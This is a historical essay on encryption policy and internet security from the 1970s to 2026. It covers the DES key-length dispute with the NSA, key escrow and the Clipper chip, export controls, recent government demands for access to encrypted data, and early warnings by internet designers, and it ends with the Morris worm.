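Diffie was suspicious before he saw the cipher. He recalled thinking in 1974 that the NSA would not want a strong national standard, because it might not be able to read messages encrypted with it, but would be badly embarrassed if caught endorsing a weak one. Hellman told the second workshop that the agency had "a vested interest in imposing a weak algorithm" and that it had set the key size.

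They were largely right about the key. By the NSA's own account, it tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. The million-chip machine could have tried every 48-bit key in under five minutes. The agency wanted a cipher that would resist everything except a massive search. In a 1979 speech its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the charge that it had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". The computer scientist Corrigan-Gibbs, who interviewed both Inman and Hellman, considers Inman's denial misleading at best (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

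Some critics also suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages without searching for the key. They were worried about the S-boxes, tables inside the cipher that replace each group of six bits with four. IBM had plainly not filled them at random, and the NSA had asked it to keep the reasons secret. Tuchman insisted, correctly, that the tables' structure made the cipher stronger. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) concludes that some of the agency's changes appear to have protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how small differences between messages change the scrambled results. Few outsiders knew about the attack at the time.

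### The Meyer letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that American law treated cryptography as a weapon and that publishing such papers without permission might count as illegal export. He gave only his home address, but journalists found that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own.

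Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. In his memo, Hellman accepted that secrecy about codes had helped the Allies win the Second World War, but argued that businesses now also needed protection and that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. Schwartz thought publication was legal. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him but could not go to jail for him. Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present their own work in October. On Schwartz's advice, they stood silently on the stage while Hellman presented it, and the government took no action.

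It had stronger powers under the patent system, as Wallerstein (1982) describes in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent in October 1977. About six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep the invention secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. It did not give a reason or say how long the order would last. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October. Inman later required a board of senior NSA staff to agree to such orders.

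### Inman's appeal and voluntary review

Inman had become director on almost the same day that Meyer wrote his letter. He first sought a law that would have let a government board restrict sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders. Congress showed no interest. He also visited universities, where researchers told him that companies would soon need cryptography and that the government would not provide it.

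In January 1979 Bobby Inman gave the first public speech by an NSA director. He said that the uncontrolled spread of cryptologic information posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests", and asked academics to help find a compromise. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. The members had no security clearances and could not judge for themselves how great the danger was, so they agreed to assume that some secrecy was necessary.

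The Public Cryptography Study Group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes or a delay and would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could ignore the advice in any case. According to the NSA's history, Hellman voted for the plan after Inman lobbied him privately.

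Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems, that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the agency had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. It remained uneasy because a "blockbuster" discovery could still reach a journal's reviewers before the agency saw it. Yet it once helped Shamir get a secrecy order lifted.

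Accounts of how the scheme ended differ. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term harm to research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. Possibly nobody formally abolished it and researchers stopped taking part. It had no way to stop authors from publishing if they refused to cooperate. MDWiki's *George Davida* cites a *New York Times* report from August 1989 about a paper on codes that circulated despite the NSA's objections.

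The compulsory review that Davida feared never came, and his protests may have helped prevent it. The NSA had more influence through money and standards. In 1980 it offered to pay for Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation. Adleman feared that the work would become classified, and the foundation funded him instead. Inman also obtained a promise that the Navy's research office would consult the NSA on cryptography grants.

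### Marks for the cryptographers

| Question | Diffie and Hellman | Tuchman |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Right: they foresaw eavesdropping and forgery on commercial networks, and the danger of a short key | Partly right: he was correct that the S-boxes strengthened DES, but dismissed the danger of a search |
| Pace | Partly right: the key proved too short, but search costs fell much more slowly than Hellman's rule implied | Wrong: he thought nobody would attempt a search machine |
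| Control point | Right: they saw that the NSA could limit the strength of ordinary encryption through the standard's key length | Not addressed |
| Institution | Right: Hellman wanted a standard with no secret design principles, and the competition of 1997 to 2000 produced one | Wrong: he defended a standard with secret design principles, and its replacement had none |
| Agreement | Right: Hellman expected the NSA to resist longer keys, and it did | Not addressed |

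Critics started from distrust, which was not a reliable guide on its own. They suspected both the key length and the S-boxes but were right only about the key length, where anyone could check the arithmetic. Tuchman's secret knowledge helped him judge the S-boxes but did not improve his forecast about key searches.

The academics also had no better technical information about key searches than IBM did. When Hellman told the workshop that IBM's own estimates were lower than the official ones, Alan Konheim of IBM replied that IBM's estimates had left out development costs. The larger disagreement was about which attackers mattered. Inman later said the aim had been to protect people and companies against everyone except a country determined to break the code. Diffie and Hellman's view that a public standard should keep out governments too, including their own, was a judgement about whom to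 trust.

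## Encryption, 1991–2026: government access to private messages

In the 1970s Diffie and Hellman argued with the NSA over the length of an encryption key. By the early 1990s an ordinary personal computer could run ciphers with far too many possible keys to search, and the argument moved to exceptional access, a built-in means for governments to read encrypted data. People who worked on encryption disagreed about such access. Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, gave away strong encryption software. Silvio Micali, a cryptographer at MIT, designed a way to split users' keys among trustees. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, defended an American government plan to hold the keys. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist whose friends wrote software for anonymous messages, expected governments to lose control altogether.

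### Zimmermann's race against a ban

A clause in U.S. *Senate Bill 266* (1991) said makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain "the plain text contents of voice, data, and other communications" when the law allowed it. The clause was not binding, and Congress soon dropped it, but Zimmermann took it as a sign that a ban was coming. "We knew we had to change the facts on the ground," he recalls in Brookings' *How Joe Biden accidentally helped us all e-mail in private*.

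Zimmermann gave his program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), to friends, and it went onto the internet on 6 June 1991. PGP encrypts each message with a new random key, then encrypts that key with the recipient's public key. Only the recipient holds the private key that recovers the random key. The first version used a weak cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself, which he replaced in 1992.

American prosecutors investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the arms export law by letting PGP spread abroad, but dropped the investigation in early 1996. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) says the investigation made the program more popular.

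Zimmermann (1996) acknowledged in his Senate testimony that encryption "can help criminals hide their activities", and compared it to cars, which pollute the air and cause traffic jams. He thought the benefits were larger and that nobody could stop encryption from spreading in a global free market.

### Micali's five trustees

Micali thought Zimmermann's side and the government's were both too extreme. In *Fair Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1993), he complained of a "one-bit debate" between complete privacy and none. He proposed a form of key escrow, in which third parties hold the means to decrypt. Each user would split a private key into five pieces and give one to each of five trustees, who might be judges or a civil rights group. The trustees would surrender their pieces only on a court order, and any four of them together would learn nothing useful.

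The difficulty is that a criminal could hand in five pieces of junk. Micali's solution lets each trustee check a piece without seeing the key. In the earlier Diffie–Hellman example, with the public numbers 23 and 5, one user's secret was 15 and the public value was 19. Suppose that user splits 15 into 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5:

| Trustee | Secret piece | Public piece (remainder of 5 to that power, divided by 23) |
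|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 20 |

Trustee C raises 5 to the third power, divides by 23, and gets a remainder of 10, which matches the public piece. A registration office then multiplies the five public pieces to get 8,000, which leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by 23. This matches the user's public value, so the secret pieces must add up to a working key, although the office has not seen any of them.

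Micali also tried to limit what police could do with a key. Users could have a different key for each month, so that police with an order for March could not read April's messages. A judge could disguise a request mathematically so that the trustees would not know whose key they were helping to recover and could not tip off the suspect.

Micali admitted that criminals could use other software. But he expected that if all the standard products had escrow, reputable companies would not build alternatives, and the customer list of any firm that did would give the police "excellent tips". PGP, however, was already free and had no customer list. His prediction was more accurate for specialist products. In 2021 the FBI and its partners announced more than 800 arrests after the bureau had secretly run Anom, a company that sold encrypted phones to criminals.

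The US government bought a licence to Micali's patented method. Leighton and a colleague at NEC (1994) questioned its claimed advantages. They later showed that a criminal could register a valid public key from which friends could work out a second key that no trustee held. Criminals could then use the official directory to exchange messages that the trustees' keys could not unlock.

### The Clipper chip

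The Clinton administration announced its own scheme, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. It was a tamper-resistant chip for telephones that used a secret 80-bit cipher designed by the NSA. Each chip had a unique key, and NIST and a division of the Treasury each held one component of it. When two people made a call, the chip encrypted their conversation with a temporary key. It also encrypted the temporary key with the chip's own key and sent the result along the line. Police with a court order could combine the two components, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

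Micali objected that whoever programmed the chips might learn both components, which would defeat the purpose of splitting them. He also disliked the cost of special hardware and the fact that users could not choose their own keys.

Denning was an unusually credible defender of the chip. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Says She Can’t Crack the Clipper Chip*, she had been a key defence witness in 1990 when prosecutors tried to jail a student for publishing a telephone company's document. The government let her and four other outsiders, including Walter Tuchman, formerly of IBM, examine the secret cipher. They found no weakness. After the NSA published the cipher in 1998, academic cryptographers found no practical way to break it either.

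In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a design flaw that let users keep the encryption but disable the police access. The receiving chip checked the access data with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A sender could generate random data until some passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes.

Few people outside the government wanted the chip. Foreign customers had no reason to buy telephones whose keys were held in Washington, and the computer industry opposed it. Because Clipper was voluntary, the people the police most wanted to listen to could use something else. Abelson (1995), in *Famous Zen koan*, set two of Denning's statements side by side. In March 1994 she said that Clipper was not a first step towards outlawing other encryption. In October 1995 she conceded that critics "make an important point when they argue that criminals will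 not use Clipper".

In *The future of cryptography*, Denning (1996) still expected some kind of escrow to succeed. She argued that manufacturers would adopt it in order to export strong products, and that customers would want it in case they lost their keys. One data-recovery firm was getting about eighteen calls a day from companies locked out of their own files. She suggested that if voluntary escrow failed, governments could license encryption products and ban the sale or distribution of unlicensed ones. Many employers do now keep recovery keys for their staff's laptops, but that demand was for stored files, and hardly anyone needs to recover a telephone call.

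### How the export controls ended

Before late 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, export controls covered products with keys longer than 40 bits. A machine as fast as the one that broke the 56-bit standard in 1998 could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Companies that sold abroad had to maintain two versions of their products or sell the weak version to everyone.

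The administration tried to use export permission to encourage escrow. In 1995 it offered to allow the export of 64-bit encryption software if approved agents held the keys. The rules of late 1996 let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. This term was broader than escrow and covered systems that let someone other than the user obtain the key.

A National Research Council committee had already advised against pushing escrow so hard. It concluded in 1996 that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages" (quoted in Vermeer). Thirteen of its sixteen members had received classified briefings, and the committee judged that the public could debate the policy properly without the classified information. That judgment undercut the common official argument that outsiders would agree if they knew what the NSA knew.

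Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher and its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed an export licence. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel ruled, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained publication. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before they did. Bernstein's victories put pressure on officials, but there was no final ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional.

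The export controls were also becoming absurd, because the government let people export source code in a printed book but not on a disk. Zimmermann published PGP's code as a book, and volunteers later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and put the program on a server in Norway.

In January 2000, new rules let companies export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a technical review. Some restrictions remained, and the old ones had done lasting damage. Vermeer notes that designers had built the weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, where it was still causing security holes decades later. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick some web browsers into using it.

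### The case against built-in access, and the reply

*The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) examined what it would take to build a system for police access, rather than whether police should have that access. Its eleven authors, who included Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued that any such system adds a second route to the message, outside the user's control, that someone has to guard. Guarding it becomes harder as the system grows. If 100 organisations held keys and each had a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach that year would be 63%.

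Splitting keys among several trustees helps a great deal if the trustees fail independently. If each of five trustees has a 1% chance of being breached in a year, the chance that intruders breach all five that year is one in ten billion. But if the trustees run the same software, intruders can use the same flaw to breach all of them, and an impostor with a convincing court order can get the key parts without breaking in.

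In 2015, all eleven wrote *Keys Under Doormats* with four others (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). *Keys Under Doormats* added an argument based on forward secrecy, the practice of creating temporary keys and deleting them after use. Modern messaging programs do this so that a thief who steals a phone's long-term key cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access for governments means that someone must be able to recover what the program was designed to destroy. The paper also argued that the extra machinery would introduce new flaws, and that stores of keys would attract skilled attackers.

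Law enforcement agencies reply that a search approved by a judge ought to work. ITIF's *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020) describes the complaint about "warrant-proof" encryption and rejects the proposed remedy. Supporters of access also argue that companies can protect very dangerous secrets, because Apple and Google already guard signing keys that could be used to put malicious software on every phone they make. Opponents answer that only a few people use a signing key, and fairly rarely, while police would want access thousands of times a year, in many countries.

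How much the police need access depends partly on how often encryption blocks their investigations. In *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Denning and Baugh (1997) reported that encryption had frustrated five FBI intercepts in 1995 and twelve in 1996. They estimated that 250 to 500 American computer investigations a year involved encryption, but found that it had not stopped most of the cases they heard about. Investigators had guessed passwords, found keys on disks or used other evidence. They warned that getting around encryption would become harder once ordinary products came with strong encryption.

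They were right about the products, as WhatsApp showed when it finished encrypting its billion users' messages in 2016. *Encryption Workarounds* (Kerr and Schneier, 2018) lists six lawful ways around encryption: find the key, guess it, compel someone to give it up, exploit a flaw, read the data while the device is in use, or find another copy. *The Key to Lawful Access*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, concludes that such alternatives are inadequate. They certainly work better for a national agency with a large budget than for a small police department. But official figures have not always supported the police case for access. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had badly overcounted.

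### The wiretap breach of 2024

A 1994 law required American telephone companies to build wiretapping access into their switches. In the 1999 revision of *Why I Wrote PGP*, Zimmermann warned that such equipment can last for generations while "laws and policies can change overnight". He feared that a future American government would abuse it.

In October 2024 reporters revealed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American telephone companies and had apparently reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency confirmed in November that the intruders had stolen call records, intercepted some people's private communications and copied information about law enforcement requests. A list of wiretaps can show a foreign intelligence service which of its spies the FBI has noticed.

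The breach is strong evidence for the cryptographers' claim that access built for police attracts hostile governments. In an earlier case, in 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. But neither case tested key escrow, and a system with split keys and few users might resist intruders better than a telephone company's. The hackers in the American breach also took a great deal of information from ordinary parts of the networks, and would have stolen call records even if Congress had never passed the wiretap law.

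The breach changed official advice. In December 2024 the cybersecurity agency told senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, its usual phrase for systems that let the company running them comply with a court order.

### Apple in Britain and scanning in Europe

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In early 2025 newspapers reported that the government had ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by its Advanced Data Protection feature, which encrypts them with keys Apple doesn't hold. The order reportedly covered users worldwide. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers in February and challenged the order before a tribunal, which rejected the government's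 request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

In August 2025 the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Apple users' encrypted data. That autumn newspapers reported a second order, limited to British users. This order would satisfy the American objection to a foreign government reading Americans' data, but not the technical objection, because Apple would still have to build the access before it could limit who used it.

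In May 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to detect child sexual abuse material. With end-to-end encryption, the only practical place to look is on the user's device before the message leaves. Software could compare each image with fingerprints of known abuse images, or use a classifier to look for new ones. This leaves the encryption intact and nobody stores keys, so much of the 1997 argument doesn't apply. The new risk is that whoever controls what the software looks for could make it search for other material, such as a political cartoon.

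Scanning would also flag innocent images. If people sent a billion images a day and a classifier wrongly flagged one in 100,000, that would be 10,000 false flags a day. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages from scanning. National governments disagreed for three years before settling in November 2025 on a position that left out compulsory scanning but let companies keep scanning voluntarily.

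### May's forecast

May had expected encryption to affect much more than messages. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), he forecast that people would trade over untraceable networks without ever learning each other's legal names, which would "alter completely" the government's ability to tax and regulate. He expected the technology to become "essentially unstoppable" within ten years, and accepted that it would create markets for stolen secrets, extortion and even assassination.

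Six years later, May credited himself in *Cyphernomicon* with foreseeing anonymous remailers, which strip the sender's name from a message, and systems based on reputation. Both existed, but most people opened accounts under their names and telephone numbers with companies that make money from knowing about them. Even WhatsApp, which cannot read its users' messages, can record who contacts whom and when. Reputation did become important in online trade, but platforms that know sellers' and drivers' identities own most of their ratings.

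Bitcoin, launched in 2009, looked more like what May had in mind. People can use it without giving their legal names, but every payment is public. If one payment draws on several addresses, the same person probably controls them all, and investigators can link such groups of addresses until one connects to an account in someone's real name. In 2022 American agents used this kind of tracing to recover $3.6 billion in bitcoin, about 94,000 of the coins that hackers had stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016.

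The real names come from exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money. American regulators said in 2013 that exchanges must follow anti-money-laundering rules, and in 2019 an international standard-setting body told governments to make exchanges identify their customers and send names with transfers. Enforcement is uneven, and some currencies hide payment details. Ransomware gangs collect large sums, and in February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. May was right that such crimes would flourish, but governments still collect taxes, and sellers who need ordinary money for expenses such as rent usually have to go through a regulated business.

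### Marks for Zimmermann, Micali, Denning and May

| Question | Zimmermann | Micali | Denning | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Partly right: wiretap systems proved dangerous, but he blamed future American governments and not foreign hackers | Partly right: criminals did adopt encryption, but he thought only corrupt trustees could endanger escrow | Partly right: encryption hampered police, but social disorder did not follow | Right: extortion and markets in stolen data grew |
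| Pace | Not addressed: he feared an early ban, but gave no date for encryption's spread | Not addressed | Partly right: she foresaw strong encryption in ordinary products, but gave no date | Partly right: encryption was unstoppable within about ten years, but anonymous markets took over twenty |
| Control point | Right: he saw that governments could not recall free software | Partly right: police did exploit sellers of criminal phones, but free software had no such sellers | Right: she said in 1997 that the big companies' main products would matter most | Wrong: he missed the power that exchanges and platforms would give governments |
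| Institution | Partly right: the export limits he opposed mostly went, but governments still seek access | Wrong: no government set up his national system of trustees | Wrong: neither public escrow nor her licensing plan took hold | Wrong: states kept their power to tax and regulate |
| Agreement | Not addressed | Partly right: he saw that people would refuse to give governments their keys, but not that they would distrust trustees too | Wrong: she expected industry and foreign governments to accept escrow | Right: he expected states to resist |

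Denning had secret information that the others lacked, which helped her judge the cipher correctly but didn't help her predict whether anyone would buy the chip. Her hopes for escrow look optimistic, but she also looked for criminal cases that encryption had ruined and published the finding that there were few. Micali had a patent to license, which gave him a reason to expect that his compromise would please both sides. May was optimistic about the technology itself. He assumed that people would trade anonymously if they could, but most preferred convenience.

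## The internet, 1964–2026: what its designers foresaw about security, privacy and abuse

Phil Zimmermann had to write a program to encrypt his email because the internet's designers had left encryption to the computers at each end of a connection. In 1964, Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, had already described a military network with encryption built in. Over the next thirteen years, he and other builders warned about spies, leaky files, weak passwords and junk messages. They were mostly right, but the people who wrote the internet's technical rules took little of their advice.

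### Packets and the end-to-end principle

In the 1960s a telephone call tied up a line for its whole length, even when neither caller was speaking. A packet-switching network lets messages share lines by cutting them into short blocks, or packets, each labelled with its destination. A switching computer briefly stores each packet, reads its label and passes it to a neighbour that appears closer to the destination. If a switch or cable fails, the other switches send later packets by another route, and the receiving computer puts the packets back in order. Baran (1964), in *On Distributed Communications*, worked out such a scheme so that messages could get through after an attack had destroyed part of the network. The Air Force never built it. In 1969 the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, started the ARPANET, a packet-switching network for universities and research firms, from which the internet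 grew.

The internet's switches do very little. They may lose, repeat or reorder packets, and the computers at the edges notice and ask for the missing ones again. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1981) made the general case for leaving such work to the edges. Even if every link checks a file for errors, a faulty switch can still garble it between links. This happened at MIT, where a switch swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes and damaged the source code of an operating system. Only the receiving computer can check the whole transfer, and once it does, checks on each link are worth having only if they improve performance.

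Saltzer and colleagues applied the same reasoning to encryption. If each link encrypts separately, a message that crosses ten links sits unencrypted in nine switches, and anyone who controls one of them can read it. Encrypting the message at the sender so that only the recipient can decrypt it prevents this. The end-to-end principle therefore allowed for security but made it the responsibility of whoever owned the computers at the edges, eventually billions of people.

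### Warnings about spies and personal records

The ninth volume of Baran's *On Distributed Communications* deals with security. The military's rules at the time were to trust anyone with a clearance and treat everyone else as a possible spy. Baran assumed that some people with clearances would be spies too, so he aimed to make stealing information too expensive to be worthwhile. He proposed encrypting each link and also encrypting messages from end to end. In December 1996, Young told a mailing list of encryption enthusiasts that Baran's old memos were good background to the current dispute over cryptography (*Baran on Net Security*).

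In July 1966 Baran testified to a House subcommittee about a proposed National Data Center, which would have brought together federal agencies' data about Americans. He warned that separate computer systems could also threaten privacy if somebody linked them. A blog post, *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020), reprints the safeguards he suggested: light encryption on lines and in files, a record of who had asked for what, an alert to a human operator when one file received too many requests, and outside auditors to look for any "secret door" that a programmer had left. He urged the industry to adopt them itself before "Big Brother" had to.

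Frank Horton, a congressman from New York, asked whether a law could require a computer to give out only statistics and never facts about individuals. Baran replied that this might be possible if one knew every question in advance, but otherwise the computer had to keep the raw records. Statistics can also reveal facts about individuals. If a user asks for the total salary of ten employees and then for the total of nine of them, the difference is the tenth person's salary.

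The public outcry ended the plan for a Data Center, but other computer systems kept spreading. In *Remarks on the Question of Privacy* (1967), Baran forecast that organisations would link their systems to save money and improve performance before the safeguards were good enough. By then he was also looking beyond voluntary action. He called for professional licensing standards in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967), and suggested in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968) that the federal government might license the people who ran the systems. In *On the Engineer's Responsibility in Protecting Privacy* (1968), he said the industry neglected safeguards because they cost money and engineers learned to do a job as cheaply as possible. Since no organisation could enforce a code of ethics, he wanted engineering schools to change what they taught.

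Willis Ware, a colleague of Baran's at RAND, helped build one of the first electronic computers in the 1940s. In April 1967 he chaired a conference session on computers shared by many remote users. *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (Ware, 1967) compared military systems with commercial ones. Both needed much the same hardware, passwords and file controls. But military users all answered to one authority that could punish them, while commercial users might come from many companies with no common authority over them. Ware thought this might call for "a monitoring and enforcement establishment". He also expected networks to become international, and asked whether a foreign government might turn its professional codebreakers on them. In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer in California, noticed an intruder in his laboratory's computers. He eventually traced the intruder to West Germany,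 where the man and his friends were selling what they found to the KGB.

Ware described security as a trade-off. An outsider will spend up to what the information is worth to steal it, and the owner will pay for protection only against the threat as the owner sees it. He did not dwell on cases where the information is about someone else. Suppose a company has a 10% chance each year of losing a million customers' records, which would cost the company $5 million and the customers $50 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $1 million a year would save the company only $500,000 a year on average, so the company would not buy it. If the customers' losses were counted too, the average saving would be $5.5 million a year, far more than the safeguard's cost. This is an argument for regulation, and Ware (1970) did say in *Computer Data Banks and Security Controls* that governments might have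 to regulate data banks, preferably before they spread.

### The code of 1973

In 1973 Ware became chairman of a committee that was advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare on personal records. Many of its members had at first seen no urgent problem, and some had expected access-control devices to prevent one. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, the committee's report of 1973, proposed a federal code with five principles:

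- Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records.
- People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organisation uses it.
- They must be able to stop an organisation from using the information for a new purpose without their consent.
- They must be able to correct the record.
- Organisations must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their purpose and take precautions against misuse.

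The code would have covered companies as well as government, with criminal penalties for violations. Congress adopted a narrower version, the Privacy Act of 1974, which required federal agencies to let people inspect and correct their records (*Creative Computing*, 1976) but left most companies alone. Holt argues in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?* that legislators were so afraid of a central government database that they ignored private firms, which then collected the data instead.

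But Ware had come to favour much the same division. *Computer Privacy and Computer Security* (Ware, 1974) recommended a general law for the public sector only, with separate laws for private industries as problems came to light. Three years later, according to *Computer Technology* (Ware, 1977), a federal privacy commission with Ware as vice-chairman concluded that one set of rules could not fit businesses that kept such different records. His caution was reasonable, since a hospital and a mail-order firm can do different kinds of damage. It also meant that American law would always come after the problem, a delay he had warned against in 1970.

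### Unequal access, weak passwords and junk mail

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who had both run the ARPA office that paid for computer research, wrote in 1968 that the effect of networks on society would depend on whether being online was a privilege or a right. If only a favoured group had access, they warned, the network might widen the gap in intellectual opportunity. They proposed no law or agency to prevent this. In 1996 Congress created telecommunications discounts for schools and libraries. By 2025 about six billion people were online, and more than two billion were not.

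"The Computer as a Communication Device," a mostly optimistic 1968 paper by Licklider and Taylor, described a program that would note what its owner read and bought, and would learn who the owner's friends were and whom the owner admired. Licklider and Taylor assumed that the program would work for its owner. Social media companies later compiled much the same information, but used it to sell advertising.

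By 1973 the ARPANET had about 40 sites. Bob Metcalfe, who was then helping to invent the Ethernet office network at Xerox, warned in *The Stockings Were Hung by the Chimney with Care* (1973) that people were using their first names, their initials or a row of keys such as ZXCVBNM as passwords. There are about eight billion possible seven-letter passwords, but an intruder who knows people's habits needs to try only a few hundred. Metcalfe also complained that people passed around the network's telephone numbers and that anyone who dialled one could connect without giving a name. Somebody had recently crashed two large computers, and two high school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password to a third. Metcalfe told the sites to take precautions but did not suggest who might enforce them.

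In *On the Junk Mail Problem* (1975), the ARPANET engineer Jon Postel was mainly worried about faulty computers that might flood others with messages, although he also mentioned senders who were "simply annoying". The paper is sometimes described as a prediction of spam. Each ARPANET computer had to read each message it received before it could discard it. Postel suggested letting the computer tell the nearest switch to refuse messages from a particular source. That switch could keep a list of refused sources and discard their messages on arrival, or pass the request to the sender's switch, which would stop the messages before they used up the network's capacity.

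Either method needs a reliable source address. On the ARPANET the switches supplied it, but on the internet the sending computer writes its own source address and can supply a false one. Email had the same weakness, because Postel's 1982 standard for sending it let senders put any name on a message. A salesman at the Digital Equipment Corporation had already sent an unwanted advertisement to nearly 400 ARPANET users in 1978.

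Ware came closer to predicting modern spam. In *Testimony before the House Subcommittee on Communications hearings*, Ware (1977) suggested laws against electronic fraud and a guarantee that subscribers would not receive unsolicited information. Congress passed a law on commercial email in 2003, but it let companies send advertisements until the recipient objected. Large email providers have probably done more than Congress to limit spam. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their messages came from, which added some of the sender verification that Postel's 1982 standard had left out.

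### Why the warnings changed so little

In August 1988 David Clark, one of the three authors of the end-to-end paper and for much of the 1980s the internet's chief protocol architect, published an account of what its designers had been trying to achieve. Their main aim was to connect existing networks. He then ranked seven further goals:

1. Keep communicating when networks or switches fail.
2. Support several types of service.
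3. Accommodate many kinds of network.
4. Let different organisations manage their own parts.
5. Be cost-effective.
6. Make it easy to attach a computer.
7. Keep account of who uses the network's resources.

Clark's list of goals does not include protection against hostile users. He explained that the order reflected a military sponsor, which cared more about keeping the network running than about billing, and that a commercial network might have had almost the reverse order. The last goal, recording who used what, would also have helped to trace abuse.

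People who worked on the early internet often say that everyone knew everyone, which was roughly true in August 1981, when the network had 213 computers, but not by October 1988, when it had about 56,000. Metcalfe had shown in 1973 that strangers were already getting in, so the designers had evidence against the assumption before they wrote the internet's rules.

The internet's designers had good reasons to leave encryption out. In the 1970s it needed expensive hardware or a lot of time on a slow computer, and somebody had to distribute the keys. Public-key cryptography made distributing keys easier, but researchers published it only in 1976, when the internet's protocols were already under development. Vinton Cerf, who designed the protocols with Robert Kahn, said in 2014 that he had worked with the NSA on a secure version but could not share its classified methods with his university colleagues.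 In 2015 he told *The Washington Post* that the designers had not concentrated on how someone might deliberately wreck the system, because getting it to work at all was difficult enough.

Those are recollections from about forty years later, and classification cannot have been the only obstacle. In *Cryptology and Data Communications*, Waters (1976) discussed encryption protocols that Stephen Kent of MIT had proposed for connections between users and computers. ARPA paid for part of the work, and none of it was classified. The agency could have required encryption once it became affordable, at least for computers it funded.

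Computer owners did not press for security either. Ware (1980), in *Security and Privacy in the 80s*, recalled that progress was very slow into the 1970s outside a few defence sites. Commercial owners began to worry after fires, bombings and sprinklers damaged some machines. As Ware had predicted in 1967, they paid for protection against the threats they could see. Most web traffic remained unencrypted until the mid-2010s, when a free service began issuing the necessary certificates and browsers started to warn people about sites without them.

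### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It exploited trust between machines and flaws in mail software and in a program that looked up users. It also guessed passwords by trying users' names, forwards and backwards, then a list of 432 common choices. Metcalfe had complained about several of these weaknesses fifteen years earlier.

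Morris apparently meant the worm to spread quietly. It checked whether each machine was already running a copy, but one time in seven it was designed to stay even if it detected one, in case an administrator had faked the response. That was far too often, and copies built up until machines could do nothing else. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers comes from a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of about 60,000. A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

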